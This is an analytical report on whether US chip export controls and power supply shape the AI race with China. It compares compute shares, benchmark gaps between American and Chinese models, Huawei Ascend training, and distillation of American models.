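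Spare electricity is most valuable to China if it can import chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would need about 6 gigawatts of electricity, which China could probably connect much faster than the United States. American officials who think electricity is China's great advantage therefore have an extra reason to restrict chip sales.

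### How American developers get around the grid

Colossus 2 runs mostly on its own power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity there, mainly gas turbines and batteries. The developer put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get permission sooner. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 239 megawatts of computing equipment were running within eight months of that date, and 946 megawatts within 16 months. Horinger took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts.

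Companies do this because electricity is cheap compared with the hardware that uses it. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites estimates of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that can run a one-gigawatt data center, $10 billion for the data center itself and $20 billion for its chips, which makes the power plant about a tenth of the total.

Waiting can easily cost more than that. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. The same delay would cost a one-gigawatt site over $5 billion, so a gas plant that opens the site a year sooner pays for itself. The paper concludes that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year earlier.

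Developers can also use the existing grid better. Power companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at those peaks. The cut is equivalent to 22 hours of full shutdown a year. But few operators do this yet, and a company using billions of dollars of chips for a training run will not want to interrupt it. Companies can also train one model across several data centers linked by fiber, so no single site needs all the power.

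### What would make power the American limit

CSIS thinks power is already the limit, because the big cloud companies cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they have, and it considers access to advanced chips a secondary concern. Other reports describe several shortages at once. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that AI companies said they might have secured too little energy, too few chips or too little data center space. If power were much scarcer than chips, buyers would postpone their orders and Nvidia would have trouble selling all it makes, which has not happened. For now, chip production seems to limit total computing capacity, while the availability of power affects where the chips go and how soon they start running.

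That could change. On-site gas works well for the first companies to try it, but they all buy from the same few turbine makers, whose customers already wait about five years. Local opposition could also block on-site gas. Research that Ostrovsky cites found that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near the first Colossus site after its turbines arrived.

Demand may outgrow every workaround. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data center capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. On current trends, American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry in 2025. The Daily Star cites a Morgan Stanley calculation that American data centers will be 44 gigawatts short between 2025 and 2028. Faster growth in memory and chip production, or the loss of transformer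 or battery suppliers, would bring the power limit closer.

Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If that is even roughly true in practice, an American company that cannot get more electricity could still multiply its computing capacity by replacing old chips, while Huawei's customers would gain much less from an upgrade.

A power shortage would also have to be extreme to erase the American lead. If 70 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, the country will receive about 16 million H100e. Even if a third of those chips sat unused for a year, the United States would still add about 12 times as much computing power as Huawei makes. About 95 percent would have to sit unused for the two amounts to be equal. That percentage would be somewhat lower after counting the other chips that Chinese companies import,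 smuggle and rent.

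## Whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI

The United States adds far more computing power each year than China does, but this gap alone doesn't show that US controls have slowed Chinese AI. For that to be true, the controls must be a main reason for China's chip shortage, the shortage must produce weaker models or keep people from using them, and the delay must be long enough to matter. There is good evidence that the controls have limited China's computing power, less evidence that its models are weaker as a result, and little agreement on how much the delay matters.

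### How much computing power China lost

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for ownership by Chinese companies, just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25 percent.

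Smuggled chips explain most of the difference. The ownership figure excludes them, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, about 3 percent of the world total, would raise China's share to a little over 8 percent. Customs records can include many smuggled chips, because a Chinese importer can legally declare them. The remaining difference of a point or two is well within the error of both estimates. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

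China's share of the world's AI chips would probably be higher without the controls. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls began. If China had kept that share of the world's AI chips, it would have at least twice the computing power it has now. But American cloud companies have greatly increased their spending since then, so China's share would have shrunk even without the controls.

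American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors do, and the ratio of computing power is also about seven to one. McGuire thinks the Chinese companies spend less because they cannot get the chips, though the matching ratios could also mean that China has fewer chips simply because its companies spend less. The large license requests for H200s and the tripling of H200 server prices in China support McGuire's explanation.

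The controls have probably denied China more computing power recently than in their first years, when Nvidia could still sell it slightly modified chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the last two years of sales make up 84 percent of all computing power ever sold, so China's older legal purchases are a shrinking share of the total.

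Some of China's chips also sit idle. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 percent may have been unused, many of them in badly run state-owned data centers. It suggests, on what it calls weak evidence, that the controls may have contributed by making chips a political priority, so that state companies bought more than they needed.

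### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from a few percent to most of a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one scale. On this index, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. A newer Epoch AI comparison finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough update of the seven-month figure.

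The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Judging by DeepSeek's own published scores, the lag was only two months.

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has closed "almost completely". In its index, the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, on a ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts China's lag at two to three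 months.

| Measure | Period | China's distance from the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open models against closed ones, Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| User votes, Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Government tests, CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, as CAISI reads them | April 2026 | 2 months |
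| Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily | Autumn 2026 | About 3 percent |

At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that new American restrictions might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict the autumn figures.

### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests matters most. These are some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

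| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100 percent | 97 percent |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 percent | 90 percent |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 percent | 74 percent |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79 percent | 46 percent |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78 percent | 44 percent |
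| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 percent | 32 percent |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so even a large difference in ability can show up as only a few points. Developers may also have trained on published questions, deliberately or not, which they can't do with questions they have never seen.

CAISI combines the tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and fits both to the results with this formula:

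chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. But CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek did not have to do. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore better evidence than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

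A percentage lead in a user-vote ranking means little, because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the best American model had a rating of 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead would be 40 points, and users would prefer its answers about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent, but users would prefer its answers just as often. Users also ask many questions that several models answer well, so their votes are a poor measure of how well models do the hardest work.

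How Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the task. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in votes on website programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments. K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that K3's cyber score is less certain than other models' because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

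Even a lag measured in months depends on how one counts it, because models improve in jumps. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released four months earlier, and just below OpenAI's o3, released in April. Three of China's best later models still scored slightly below o3 in early December, nearly eight months after its release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 proposes avoiding this problem by fitting a smooth trend to each country's models and measuring the distance between the lines.

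The same problem may affect the four-month figure for open models. Those models were also 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI has found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of 8 points would normally take about seven months. Either American progress sped up in 2026 or the timing of releases made the open models look closer than they were.

All these measures compare released models, so the gap looks smaller when an American company holds back its best model. A reasonable estimate of the gap in autumn 2026 is about six months, though anything from three to nine months is plausible.

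### How a sevenfold shortage becomes a lag of months

AI developers increase the computing power they use so quickly that even a large advantage in computing power corresponds to a short lead in time. This may help explain why China lags by only half a year, even if the United States has seven times as much computing power.

Suppose Chinese developers always have a seventh as much computing power as American ones, and both use equally good methods. McGuire reports that the computing power in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If better algorithms also cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year, effective computing power grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year. Then:

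lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) / ln(yearly growth) = ln 7 / ln 12.6 = 0.77

A sevenfold ratio in computing power would cause a lag of about nine months, close to what CAISI measured, so a shortage of this size could by itself explain the whole lag. Tightening the controls would have a modest effect on timing, since halving China's computing power again would add only about three months. If effective computing power grew just fourfold a year, however, the same sevenfold ratio would cause a lag of 17 months.

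The calculation describes national averages and fits individual models badly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with less than 1 percent of the computing power that xAI used for Grok 4. K2 came out four months later and scored 145 to Grok's 147. The estimate for Grok is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in computing power. Moonshot evidently got far more out of its computing power in the final training run than xAI did, or made good use of others' earlier work.

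### Training on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei Ascend chips is the best-known case of a delay involving Chinese hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Ascends after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips instead and used Ascends only to run the model. The failure was the main reason it missed a planned launch in May.

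American controls were only part of the cause, since DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips and tried Ascends under pressure from the Chinese government. But the episode shows what would happen to a company with no Nvidia chips left. DeepSeek's researchers found that an Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire. Based on its rated speed, it should reach nearly 80 percent.

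Other developers have trained models on Ascends. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of the chips. Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascends by January 2026. Huawei knows its own hardware better than any customer does, and an image generator is much easier to train than a leading language model. Still, the obstacles seem to be immature software and a shortage of chips, both of which can improve.

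### Distillation, money and the missing comparison

Chinese developers also use American models to train their own. In a practice called distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model.

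Distillation saves computing power because an answer that took a lot of computing to produce can be reused in training many times. In effect, the developer of the student model benefits from American chips without having them. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice is common, but not how many months it saves.

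Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new American rule on renting chips took effect only on November 19, so it is unlikely to have caused most of the original delay. The same person said, however, that the rule could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship is also stalled.

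If distillation has closed much of the gap, the chip controls may have hurt China's ability to develop AI independently more than the measured lag suggests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. That would make sense if American models had refused many of Moonshot's questions about attacks, leaving it fewer answers to copy.

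DeepSeek grew out of a wealthy hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Other Chinese developers may well be short of capital. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With that income, they would struggle to match American spending even if they could buy any chip.

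Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. France is a crude comparison, because its leading developer, Mistral, can buy Nvidia's best chips. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. Access to chips is therefore not enough to keep up with the leaders. But France has a smaller economy and fewer AI researchers than China, so we can't infer from its experience how well DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

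Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls doesn't show whether they slowed it either. Zhang says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, which would mean the gap shrank while the controls were in force. Epoch AI's longest measured lag since 2023 is 14 months, so he probably exaggerates how much China has caught up. Epoch AI's comparison begins after the first broad chip controls, so it gives no baseline from before them.

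### Where the shortage hurts most

Training one good model takes a small part of a large developer's computing power. A company with 10,000 H800s has about 88 million chip-hours a year, and the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million, or 3 percent. The company can spend the rest on experiments and running models for customers, so it has to cut those activities when chips are scarce.

Running fewer experiments gives a company fewer chances to find better methods, which would delay its releases more than it would produce an obviously bad model. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with its plans expect that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If each new model were four months behind the American leaders at release, a six-month interval would leave Moonshot's best model 4 to 10 months behind,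 or seven on average. A 12-month interval would widen that range to 4 to 16 months, or ten on average. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and AI companies are together clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. These warnings come from people who might want Washington to ease its restrictions, but they are specific enough to check. If Moonshot releases a strong model on its usual schedule in 2027, the rental rule will have mattered less than expected.

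Chip shortages are already limiting Chinese companies' ability to serve AI customers. DeepSeek restricted paid access to its models after R1 became popular in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business said that year that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. The shortage also keeps China from building AI data centers for other countries. AI Frontiers identified only one such plan, to install 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement.

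Open Chinese models can become popular abroad without using much of China's computing power. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model over 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. These figures don't show how much Chinese computing power was used, because a company that publishes its models' weights lets others run them. An American host, for example, can serve a Chinese model on American chips.

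They also bring their developers less money. At DeepSeek's input price for its larger V4 Pro model, 85 trillion tokens would cost about $150 million. A "Flash" model is presumably cheaper, and some of the revenue would go to other companies that host it. China's low share of AI revenue therefore reflects low prices and free downloads as well as scarce chips.

### Where the main positions part

McGuire argues that the controls work and should remain strict. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so chips are the one American advantage that counts. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse because demand for computing power grows much faster than Huawei's output. However, Chinese models' lag behind American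 ones hasn't clearly grown along with the shortage, which weakens his case.

AI Frontiers distinguished the controls on chipmaking tools from those on chips. It argued that without the tool controls, SMIC would have received an EUV machine in 2019 and might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. It found that hardware limits had "not really" hindered the quality of Chinese models. But it said the gap could widen within a year or two as American companies built much larger data centers, and that running models at scale was already harder for Chinese companies. The argument about chipmaking tools has held up well. The judgment on model quality relied on public benchmarks like those on which CAISI's tests later found little difference between Chinese and American models.

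Chatham House maintains that hardware controls alone cannot stop China. It points to smuggling and more efficient algorithms, and argues that a country can gain more from using modest models widely than from owning the best one. Distillation strengthens this case because it can transfer a model's abilities across borders without shipping any hardware. But supporters of the controls mostly claim that they slow China down, which is harder to dispute.

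The controls may also have changed the kind of AI that China develops. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how often programmers "forked" language-model software projects, or copied them for their own use. Around major American policy announcements, forks of China-associated projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward compressing models and running them efficiently.

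The difference in forks is about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks, and it is only a correlation. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the October 2022 controls and gave programmers everywhere a reason to copy such software. China's government had already been promoting open software for years. Start-ups also have commercial reasons to give models away, since free models attract users. The controls probably encouraged the shift rather than started it.

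| Positions | What they disagree about | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire and AI Frontiers | Whether fewer chips make Chinese models worse | The steady lag favors AI Frontiers; longer delays in 2027 would favor McGuire |
| McGuire and Chatham House | Whether efficiency can replace chips | Kimi K2's small training run favors Chatham House, but American companies can copy efficient methods |
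| McGuire and Jin and colleagues | Whether strict controls strengthen China's open models | Whether Chinese companies would stop publishing their models if they had more chips |
| AI Frontiers and Chatham House | Whether any hardware chokepoint lasts | SMIC still lacks EUV machines seven years after the blocked delivery, which favors AI Frontiers |
| AI Frontiers and Jin and colleagues | Whether a chip shortage limits the spread of Chinese AI | How much of the use of Chinese models takes place on foreign companies' chips |
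| Chatham House and Jin and colleagues | Whether adding limits on cloud and model access would help | Whether Chinese developers rely more on open models after the restrictions of November 2026 |

The evidence is strongest for limits on chipmaking tools and weakest for the claim that chip controls have had no effect. Chinese developers' accounts, high prices and results on unpublished tests all suggest some delay. It seems fair to guess that the controls account for a few months of China's current lag, though distillation has hidden part of their effect.

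### What a lead of some months is worth

Seven months of progress at the recent rate is about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A difference that large can determine whether a model is useful for difficult tasks. If a program needs ten correct steps in a row, it will work about half the time when each step has a 93 percent chance of success, but about once in a thousand attempts when each step has a 50 percent chance.

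Many customers don't need the best model. The House committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A company that sorts invoices with AI may be happy with a model some months behind the best if it costs less, so a lead of that length does little to protect American sales to such customers.

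The lead gives the United States time to strengthen its security. If American models can find a new kind of software flaw seven months before Chinese ones can, American developers can use those months to find and repair those flaws. The benefit depends on how quickly companies install the repairs, and many are slow. A military also needs time to build a new model into its weapons and planning. If that takes three years, a half-year lead in models may make little difference.

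Measuring the lead in months becomes misleading when progress speeds up. In the earlier calculation, if both countries' rate of progress doubled, the lag would fall from nine months to four and a half, but the gap in ability at any moment would stay the same. Reports that China is only a few months behind could therefore be correct even if China has not narrowed the gap in ability.

The lead could also grow by itself. If better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, the leading country gets that help first, and an advantage in chips lets it run more copies of its models. Chinese developers could get some of the same help by using American models, for as long as American companies allow it.
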